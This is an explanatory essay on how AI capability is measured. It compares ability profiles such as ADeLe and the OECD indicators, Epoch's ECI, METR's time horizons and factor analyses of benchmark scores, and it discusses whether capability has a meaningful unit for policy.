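Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they used only questions that were at least as demanding on that scale as on any other, and found the level at which the model would succeed half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the set had included 500 copies of each level-5 question, its score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been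 4.3.

A profile can explain a failure that averages would not predict. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25, so comparing averages suggests that the system will succeed. But the task requires level 4 on the second ability and the system has only level 2, so it will probably fail.

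The method also shows how much benchmarks mix abilities. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also depended considerably on almost every other ability. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, compared what 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with what they do measure. The best, SciBench, had a validity score of 40%, and nine scored zero. This fits Thomson's alternative to a single common ability. Scores on a maths benchmark and a coding benchmark may correlate because both require reading comprehension and logic.

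The 15 models ranked differently on different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on size, with larger models doing better. Models trained to reason step by step, even small ones, did better at logic, quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The evidence on understanding other minds is weaker because it comes from only about 300 questions.

### How well profiles predict success

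If a question's demands matter, they should help predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical model for each AI system to predict this from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They judged the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a question the system answered correctly had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. AUROC averaged 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks.

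A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did as well as the statistical model on familiar tasks but reached only 0.79 on unfamiliar ones. The ratings seem to predict success on new tasks better than patterns in the wording do. The language model also took 300 hours on a GPU for each system, while the statistical model took four seconds on an ordinary processor once the ratings existed.

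Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, gives a prediction accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The AUROC values for those two models on familiar tasks were 0.88 and 0.87, so the 88% is probably an AUROC rather than the share of correct predictions.

These results are weaker evidence against a single scale than they first seem. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model's average accuracy has an AUROC of only 0.5, because it gives every question the same chance of success. But a single scale can also allow for some questions being harder than others. A fairer baseline would give each model one ability and each question one difficulty, and the comparison with average accuracy doesn't show how much better 18 scales would do than this baseline. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of their dimensions predicted success about as well as the full set, so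 a useful profile may need more than one number but far fewer than 18.

One clear advantage of ADeLe over the ECI is that it estimates a model's abilities from that model's answers alone, so adding new models doesn't change the results for old ones. The ADeLe Team also point out that METR's time horizon resembles one of their 18 scales, which measures the time a person would need for a task, and argue that other dimensions add a lot of predictive power.

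The 15 models are now old, and the ADeLe Team have called for new versions of the method because AI has improved quickly. The scales have no upper limit, so researchers can add harder questions without rescaling earlier results.

### Levels assigned by experts

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a simpler set of profiles. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025 as a trial version, have five levels in each of nine areas: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Experts assign the levels after reviewing benchmarks and examples of AI systems. In language, a level 1 system matches keywords, while a level 5 system handles style, tone and humour and can learn any language from a small amount of data.

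The OECD put ChatGPT-4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, both at level 2 in social interaction. ChatGPT had a strong social memory but no body and limited perception of social cues. AIBO had a body, basic social perception and an identity of its own, but was worse at solving social problems. Nobody would use one in place of the other, so even the OECD's nine-part profile can hide large differences, because each level summarizes several abilities.

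Problem solving raised a similar difficulty. The OECD rated language models at level 3 for taking on problems in everyday language, but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle reliably. Older planning programs were at level 2 and outperformed humans in well-defined areas such as logistics. These ratings describe earlier systems and are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026.

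The ADeLe Team think their method is more robust because it uses models' actual results, but they accept that the OECD's is simpler and can be useful to policymakers. A minister can read a description of level 3 and understand it. But the OECD's levels may quickly go out of date, and there is no direct test of whether they predict success on a new task.

### Uneven abilities

Researchers often call AI systems' abilities "jagged" because the systems far exceed people at some tasks and fall short at others that people find easy. Prunty and colleagues point out that language models contain far more factual knowledge than any individual, while systems that seem highly capable can still be unreliable at perceiving and acting in cluttered physical surroundings. An employer can't safely assume that an AI system that can explain tax law can also keep track of objects that are out of sight, as they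 usually could with a person.

The leading models of 2026 are uneven too. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, led in maths but not in software engineering. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of six systems that Prunty and colleagues tested, was well ahead of the others in planning but weak at keeping track of objects.

An AI system can be jagged compared with people without being jagged compared with other AI systems. If every language model is strong on facts and weak on physical objects, their profiles have the same shape, and one number may rank them well, but it would still be a bad way to compare any of them with a person. As with scaled aircraft, how much a single number leaves out depends on what it is used to compare. The ADeLe Team therefore go too far when they argue that it is inconsistent to call models jagged and also to say that they have only one to three underlying abilities.

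### A test on workplace tasks

Prunty and colleagues tested how similar the shapes are. In a study published in August 2026, they used ADeLe's approach with a different list of 18 abilities, chosen for their relevance to ordinary work. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated the demands of about 19,500 benchmark questions. Their ratings differed too much on two abilities, so Prunty and colleagues dropped those two. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because questions that demanded one ability in a group usually demanded the others too.

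The profiles of three Gemini models from Google and three OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini) had very similar shapes. The models were consistently strong in factual memory, language and social understanding, and consistently weak in planning, reasoning about actions and tracking objects. They differed mainly in overall level. On a logarithmic scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.70, Gemini 3 Flash 3.38, and the other four between about 2.6 and 2.9.

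The ranking also hardly changed across kinds of work. Prunty and colleagues estimated how well each system suited 18 activities, including analysing data, managing people and writing code. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second on all 18. The order changed among the other four systems, where GPT-4o mini did relatively well at building rapport.

This partly supports the single-scale view. For someone choosing among these six systems for office work, one number would have been almost as useful as the whole profile. It also suggests that the reversal in the example of systems A and B, though mathematically possible, may be uncommon among language models.

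But the ranking was stable partly because nearly all the activities gave substantial weight to planning and control, where the Gemini 3 models had their biggest advantage. On planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next-best system 2.37, while differences in knowledge and language were relatively small. The lead would have been much smaller on a set of activities that depended mostly on factual recall.

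Some of the common shape may also come from the rating scales. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 on one ability is as hard as level 4 on another. If the levels for tracking objects are stricter than those for factual memory, every system will look weak at tracking objects. The better evidence is therefore that the gaps between systems varied from one ability to the next.

The selection of systems was also narrow. All six were language models from two companies, and none was a leading model by the end of 2026. More varied systems might have less similar profiles. The questions were almost entirely text, and Prunty and colleagues tested the models without the tools that people often give them at work. A program that records where things are, for example, could make up for a model's weakness at tracking objects.

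### From a profile to a decision

The main objection to profiles is that they are hard to use. Scoring 15 models on 18 abilities gives a buyer 270 numbers but no recommendation. A government deciding whether to allow a sale needs a yes or no answer. Critics can fairly say that someone will still have to reduce the profile to one number eventually.

Defenders of profiles accept this but think the reduction should come after the user has specified the task. Prunty and colleagues, for example, asked employees in six kinds of work to choose their five most important activities and, for each one, to divide 100 points among the five abilities it most required. After excluding low-quality responses, they had answers from 410 people. Prunty and colleagues used the points as weights to combine each system's abilities into a single suitability score for each activity.

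The result also depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Suppose one system has abilities of 9 and 1 and another has 4 and 4, with equal weights. The ordinary average is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. The geometric mean, here the square root of the product, is 3 for the first and 4 for the second, so the order reverses. If the task requires both abilities, only the lower one may matter, and the comparison is then 1 against 4. Prunty and colleagues used the geometric mean as a compromise. When they varied this choice and the sharpness of the weights, an average of nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise rankings of the six systems stayed the same.

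This makes profiles usable, but the scores have limits. They can be used to compare how well systems suit an activity, but not to estimate how likely a system is to succeed, because the employees rated how important each ability was, not the level required. People may also misjudge which abilities they use without thinking. AI systems may also work differently from people. Prunty and colleagues suggest that human programmers depend heavily on planning, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns, so weights based on human work could be misleading.

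Keeping the abilities separate until the end lets a company update its tests and weights independently, which an index with built-in weights doesn't allow. The company can test a new model and reuse the old weights, or ask its staff for new weights when the work changes and reuse the old tests.

A regulator could sometimes avoid weights by setting a minimum level for each of the few abilities that a dangerous task requires. A model would cross the threshold only if it met every minimum, so its skill at something unrelated, such as translation, would not affect the result. The regulator would still have to know which abilities the task requires and at what level they become dangerous. Employees can describe what their daily work demands, but few people have comparable experience designing weapons.

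## The case that capability has no fixed unit

The ECI and ability profiles both give models numerical scores, and readers tend to subtract one score from another to see how far apart two models are. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that these differences have no settled meaning, even when the models' ranking is clear.

Suppose the best models of three successive years have capabilities of 1, 2 and 4. The second gain is twice the first, so progress is accelerating. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same capabilities are 0, 1 and 2, and progress is steady. Squaring the original numbers gives 1, 4 and 16, and the second gain is four times the first. All three scales put the models in the same order, so a ranking can't show which scale is right.

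### From a score to what people care about

A test score is only indirect evidence of the ability most people want to know about. A maths score is evidence of how well a model answers maths questions, which is in turn evidence of how good it is at mathematics. Lewis argues that a ranking by score can still hold for ability even when both correlations are imperfect. For example, the person who scores higher on a maths test is probably better at maths. The correlations do need to be reasonably strong, because two weak positive correlations can leave no correlation overall. Two correlations of 0.8 guarantee an overall correlation of at least 0.28.

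The size of a difference in a measurement matches the size of the difference in ability only when the two are almost exactly linked. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the time is almost exactly what we mean by speed. Faster footballers tend to be better footballers, but doubling a player's speed wouldn't make them twice as good. The best players are only slightly ahead of ordinary professionals on physical measures, yet they may earn many times as much and win many times as many championships. Neither comparison gives the true ratio of their ability at football.

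The value of a gain in score also depends on what the system is used for. An autopilot that gives the right control input 99% of the time may be as useless as one that does so 90% of the time, while a system that made a scientific breakthrough on 1% of its attempts would be extraordinary.

Games are a partial exception, because being good at chess is mostly a matter of winning, and chess ratings come from a model in which doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against every opponent. But someone can win reliably without being much better. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob and that an employer can detect differences of 1%. Alice will get the job almost every time, so a rating based on job offers would put her far above Bob. If the employer were less perceptive, the gap between their ratings would be much smaller.

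Recent data suggest that benchmark scores only loosely predict performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths implied by ECI scores with the lengths of research tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the implied lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that the gap was growing, so the benchmarks and the internal work give different rates of progress as well as different levels, and a constant correction would not reconcile them.

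### Where the ECI gets its equal steps

The ECI uses a logistic curve to convert scores into positions. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, going from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are all gains of about one unit. With a straight line, the same gains would be unequal, at 23, 15 and 7 points.

Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% to benchmark data, it did about as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 for the line and 0.864 for the curve. The data hardly distinguish between the two, so the choice between them determines the sizes of the steps on the capability scale, much as the designers of IQ tests decide that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145.

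Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because another reasonable curve would leave the broad picture much the same. Even replacing every ECI value with the model's rank changes little, since the two correlate at about 0.97. But rank is clearly a bad measure of amount, because a company could release a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one, and its best model would climb a hundred places instead of one. A chart can therefore look smooth and sensible even if equal steps on it don't represent equal gains in capability.

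A more serious difficulty is the assumption that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched. Statisticians can drop this assumption and require only that better models score higher (Mokken scaling), but then they can only rank the models. If they instead selected benchmarks whose curves are equally steep, a gain of one unit would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every benchmark. That would be a real interval scale for answering benchmark questions, though not necessarily for mathematics or programming.

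The fitted steps don't always match people's impressions. Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 might be twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data had made the older estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the sizes just reflect the method's assumptions. Epoch describes its scale as linear in how impressive a gain is, so people's impressions are weak evidence against that description.

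Education researchers have a similar problem when they link tests for different school years to measure how fast children learn. Depending on the method, the same children's learning can seem to speed up or slow down as they get older. Those researchers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, far more data than Epoch has.

### METR's time horizon

METR tries to avoid arbitrary units by measuring tasks in human working time. Its main figure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

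Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR gets the human times for its 228 tasks. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's figure. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

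chance of success = logistic(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* is the steepness. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. With natural logarithms and a steepness of 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. If the steepness is 2, it has an 80% chance on a one-hour task.

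The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. METR notes that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon can also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is therefore only one part of what makes a task hard for an AI model.

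Published horizons have grown quickly. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5's was 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's was 719 minutes, or just under 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's update followed in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

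The update included longer tasks and some that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on programming tasks evidently doesn't carry over to every other kind of week-long work.

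### How precise the horizons are

The value for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and says not to take the central figure literally. Few tasks were long enough to test the model properly, and the human times for long tasks were more often estimates.

METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowered it from 12 hours to 9, even though this change only added successes. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

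The trend in time horizons is more stable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

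In a reply to critics, one of the main researchers behind the original time-horizon paper, writing for METR (2026), defended the core results but thought many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. This answers the complaint about precision, but more precise measurements still wouldn't show that an extra hour of horizon is always the same amount of capability.

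### One version step against all earlier progress

Lewis tests that idea by assuming that capability is proportional to the horizon. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and the horizon of Opus 4.6 was 426 minutes longer. On that assumption, one version step would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. Few people who used both models would agree that the difference was that large.

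The comparison depends partly on an unusually high and uncertain value. At 80% reliability, the same step was only about 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But better data would not remove the problem, because any quantity that keeps doubling gains as much in its latest doubling as in its whole earlier history. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all gains up to Opus 4.1, on both the 50% and the 80% horizon.

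Correcting the horizons by a constant factor doesn't make the comparison more plausible. If horizons for real work were a tenth as long, every step would also be a tenth as large, so the steps' relative sizes would stay the same. Measured in doublings, Opus 4.6 was about 1.3 above Opus 4.5, which was about 6.2 above GPT-4. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 then looks about a fifth as large as the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, which is much easier to believe.

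Lewis proposes that human completion time grows exponentially with difficulty. An adult who knows the times tables can recall an answer much faster than a child can work it out. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that would take a doctoral student in mathematics far less time. This fits research on human response times, in which a more able person tends to take a constant fraction of the time a less able person needs. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's code, so the length of a "two-hour task" depends on who attempts it.

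If this is right, a model's time horizon will grow exponentially as the difficulty of the tasks it can do increases steadily. On METR's tasks, each additional six percentage points of raw score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. The same results can therefore show steady progress on one chart and explosive progress on another. A commenter on the essay objected that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units. Lewis makes largely the same point, but it doesn't settle which of the units, if either, is proportional to capability.

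Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI models and compared this with the time humans took. Difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is good evidence that doublings are a better unit than hours but are still uneven. It can't establish a true unit, because the difficulty scale also depends on a logistic curve.

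Lewis accepts that there is some force to the argument that time is the right unit because employers pay for labour by the hour. But that unit would also make the doctoral student thousands of times better at maths than the child. Productivity also hasn't followed horizons closely. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% loss of productivity to a 20% gain.

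### The acceleration of 2024

The ECI and METR's horizons both began rising faster in 2024, which seemed to make an error in either one less likely. Lewis argues that both may have the same fault. Reasoning models arrived around the same time as many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, so researchers began to test models on what the newest models did best.

This can make measured progress accelerate even if no ability improves faster than before. Suppose knowledge rises by 1 unit every year and reasoning by 2. An index that measures mostly knowledge until 2024 and mostly reasoning afterwards will show the rate of progress nearly doubling.

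Lewis reran Epoch's method and found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the method's penalty on extreme values. WeirdML, a single benchmark with low steepness, showed no acceleration. An index of only maths benchmarks did accelerate, though perhaps by less than the full ECI. Most of those maths benchmarks were new and steep.

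METR's tasks change in a similar way as they get longer. The easiest quarter or so are mostly single software actions, while the harder ones require many actions in a row. A model that gets each action right 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of completing 50 in a row. At 99%, the chance is about 61%. A small improvement in single actions therefore produces a large improvement on long tasks, so steady progress would appear to speed up once models reached the long tasks. METR's chart of scores bends at about that point.

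Lewis calls the case far from conclusive and lists several weaknesses:

- The cut at 2024 is arbitrary, and the averages give rarely used benchmarks the same weight as popular ones.
- Some benchmarks had no release date in Epoch's data, so Lewis looked the dates up, possibly with errors.
- Lewis did not refit the index on only the older or only the newer benchmarks.
- Older benchmarks may look less steep only because most of the models tested are recent and score near the top of them.
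- The new benchmarks may really be steeper, in which case Epoch's method may have allowed for this correctly and the acceleration may be real.

The last possibility is important because the ECI formula estimates steepness so that steeper benchmarks don't distort the results. Differences in steepness alone are therefore not evidence of an error. Lewis's argument also depends on the claim that the benchmarks came to measure something different. The steepness data are consistent with that claim but don't establish it.

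The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could also have contributed to the 2024 acceleration, since horizons would grow quickly while models passed through it. Leading models passed through it between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a period that includes the acceleration. But horizons kept doubling every few months after that, so the flat stretch can't explain the whole trend. The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of an acceleration than it first seemed, but the alternative explanation is also unproven.

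### Michell's objection and the thermometer

The psychologist Joel Michell raised the underlying objection about tests of people. According to Lewis, Michell argues that psychologists assume traits such as intelligence are quantities when they choose their statistical models, so the results can't show that these traits are quantities. The scores would have equal steps even if people could only be ranked on the trait.

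Michell also noticed that the logistic method loses its unit of measurement as a test becomes perfect, which seems strange. The method gets its distances from inconsistent results, such as a model that passes a question 70% of the time. Suppose instead that every question had an exact threshold, so that everyone above it succeeded and everyone below it failed. Someone who passed the ten easiest questions would be better than someone who passed nine, but nothing would show how far apart the questions were. One possible answer is that inconsistency is part of ability, and success rates carry information that a simple pass or fail does not. That works only if the inconsistency comes from the ability and not from errors in the test.

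The history of temperature gives more reason for hope. People could tell hot from cold long before they had a unit of temperature, and early thermometers disagreed. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly uneven rates, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at two fixed points can differ in between. Mercury also freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures that people want to measure. In *Inventing Temperature*, which Lewis cites, the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how scientists used imperfect instruments to improve their theories, then used those theories to build better instruments. Eventually they had a scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid.

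AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists. They can reset a model and repeat a test without tiring it, or remove parts of it to see what changes. The error that language models make in predicting text also falls in a regular way as training compute grows, which might one day support a theory of capability. But Lewis thinks the comparison with temperature is optimistic. Readings from early thermometers differed by small amounts, while AI progress looks linear on the ECI and exponential when measured by time horizons. AI capability also has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water, and people disagree far more about how capable a model is than about whether water is hot.

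One commenter replied that even temperature involves a choice. A degree near absolute zero matters a great deal to someone building a quantum computer, while an astronomer may ignore a difference of a million degrees. The commenter advised choosing a practical outcome and finding measurements that predict it. Lewis reaches much the same conclusion about policy.

### What this leaves for policy

Some rules already depend on a unit of capability. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026),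 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate as roughly twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

Part of that estimate comes from the ECI, so it depends on whether recent ECI points are the same size as earlier ones. Davidson (2026) also uses the ECI as a quantity in *Updates from METR report*, asking whether gains in ECI increase research effort enough to make further gains come faster. If Lewis is right, using a different scale could change the answer even if the models stayed the same.

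Anthropic could avoid the problem by comparing how long the same progress takes with and without AI's help. If getting from one particular model to the next took six months with AI and would have taken twelve without it, AI doubled Anthropic's speed over that period, whatever the unit of capability. But nobody observes how long the work would have taken without AI. Rules about a country's lead can also avoid units. Officials can count the months between an American model's release and the release of the first Chinese model that matches it on chosen tests, which requires only a ranking of the models and their release dates.

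For broader questions, Lewis recommends evidence about specific outcomes. Someone who wants to know whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk can look at attacks, insurance premiums, newly discovered software flaws, test results and testimony from people in the field. Combining these into one number would require further choices, but each describes something people already have reason to care about.

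Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI as a whole. The price customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. It is also much easier to see why it would matter if unemployment doubled than to say what an ECI of 300 would mean.

Economic measures also have problems. Different indicators can disagree, as AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially while effects on employment have been hard to detect. Extrapolation is risky too. One commenter noted that Anthropic's revenue, if its trend continued, would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. Economic effects also appear late, after companies have changed how they work, and sales figures are almost no help in judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. An export control has to work before the harm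 occurs, so regulators would still need to test dangerous abilities directly.

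## How many separate abilities do benchmark scores reveal?

Supporters and critics of a single capability scale agree that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, but they disagree about why. All the scores may depend on one ability, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time, so that newer and larger models are better at everything. Researchers have tried to settle this with factor analysis, a method that grew out of Spearman's work on school marks. They have found between one and eight factors, depending on the data and the method.

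### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unseen variables, called factors, that would produce the observed correlations. With one factor, each model has a single value *F*, and

score = loading × *F* + remainder.

The score here is the number of standard deviations above or below the benchmark's average. The loading is how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor, and the remainder covers everything specific to that benchmark, including luck. With several factors, each benchmark has a loading on each of them. A program finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations, and researchers then name the factors. If only the arithmetic and algebra benchmarks have high loadings on a factor, they might call that factor mathematical ability. The name is an interpretation, because the program uses only the scores.

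Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Factors cover only the variation that benchmarks share, while components also include variation specific to one benchmark, so the percentages of variation explained aren't directly comparable between the two methods.

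The average correlation almost entirely determines the size of the first component. If *p* benchmarks all have pairwise correlation *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*p* − 1)*r*) / *p* of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) covers 12 benchmarks with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The formula gives 81%, and the actual first component accounted for 79.4%. Once the average correlation is known, a large first component is therefore no further evidence that a single ability causes the correlations.

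### Deciding how many factors to keep

An analysis of 12 benchmarks can produce 12 components, most of them little more than noise, so researchers need a rule for how many to keep. They measure the size of a component (its eigenvalue) in units of one benchmark's variation, so the sizes of the 12 components add up to 12. Under Kaiser's rule, they keep every component larger than 1. In parallel analysis, they generate many sets of random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks, and keep a component only if it is larger than 95% of its counterparts in the random data.

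In Zhu's data, the two largest components had sizes of 9.53 and 0.91, and the thresholds from random data were 1.79 and 1.57, so both rules keep one factor. But the Bayesian information criterion selected four factors for the same scores. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is larger than chance would produce, while the information criterion keeps one if it improves the description of the correlations enough to justify the extra parameters. The criterion can therefore detect a small but real ability that parallel analysis misses.

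Parallel analysis can also detect smaller factors when a dataset includes more models, because chance correlations shrink. With Zhu's 96 models, a second component needed an eigenvalue above 1.57, but with several thousand models the threshold would be little more than 1.

The choice of benchmarks also limits which abilities researchers can find. A factor consists of what several benchmarks have in common, so if only one of them uses images, any ability to interpret images will be counted in that benchmark's remainder. Zhu's 12 benchmarks include no image tests, so no rule for keeping factors could have revealed a visual ability.

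### Three factors, then one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, compared 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on most pairs of tasks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.56. A procedure that balances fit against simplicity suggested three factors, which Burnell and colleagues interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores.

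The factors overlapped, with comprehension and reasoning correlating at 0.51, and larger models tended to do better on all three. But instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). This is hard to explain with a single ability, because any change to that ability should move all the scores in the same direction. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.11 to 0.69 for reasoning and −0.72 to −0.17 for language modelling. The three-factor model also reproduced the correlations between benchmark scores poorly. Its fit was 0.70 on a measure where researchers usually want at least 0.9.

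In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They found one general factor across 12 tests and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The mean correlation between tests was 0.73, according to Zhu, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human test batteries. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or learned skill.

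The two results conflict less than the numbers of factors suggest. Ilić and Gignac's tests covered reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, but not the plain word prediction that defined one of Burnell and colleagues' factors. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflict as a sign that such studies have not met the method's requirements, one of which is a set of tests covering most of the relevant abilities.

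Later counts also differ. According to Zhu, Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, using Kaiser's rule and a target for the total variation explained. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used parallel analysis on 156 models and ten benchmarks and found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation.

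### Whether the general factor is only model size

If larger models are better at everything, a general factor might just measure size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this on 4,395 models and 19 sets of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Kearns used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. There were five, and the largest accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Models' scores on that factor rose with their number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, with an R² of 0.474. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the task scores, the mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concluded that a general factor of this kind is "best explained as a proxy for model scale".

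The fall in the correlations doesn't support that conclusion as well as it seems to. Suppose that one ability does lie behind all the scores and that larger models have more of it. Removing the effect of size then removes part of the ability as well. If the tasks correlate at 0.64 only because of this ability, it accounts for 64% of the variation in each score, and the other 36% is specific to the task. If size accounts for 47.4% of the variation in ability, removing it leaves 0.64 × 0.526, or about 0.34, alongside the 0.36. The new correlation is

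0.34 / (0.34 + 0.36) ≈ 0.48,

which is what Kearns found. The real tasks don't all correlate equally, so the close match is partly luck. But a fall of this size is about what a single ability would produce, so it can't count as evidence against one.

Kearns's predictions suggest that model size is not the only thing that scores on different tasks have in common. For each set of tasks, Kearns used the lower-scoring 80% of models to predict the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error averaged 3.56 for predictions from size alone, 1.47 for predictions from five principal components of the scores on the other tasks, and 1.16 for Kearns's own model, which combines size with factors. The comparison favours the last two methods because they use five numbers per model instead of one. Even so, the scores on the other tasks should not have helped this much if the common factor were only size.

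Kearns's combined model also broke up the dominant factor, leaving three large ones with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. This happened because Kearns had converted the scores with a logistic curve, not because of size. The conversion alone gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the choice of curve, which determines how large the steps on the ECI are, can also determine how many large factors appear.

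### What changed when reasoning models arrived

Release date creates the same problem as size. Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and the mean correlation was still 0.71. The general tendency of newer models to be better therefore explains some of the pattern but not all.

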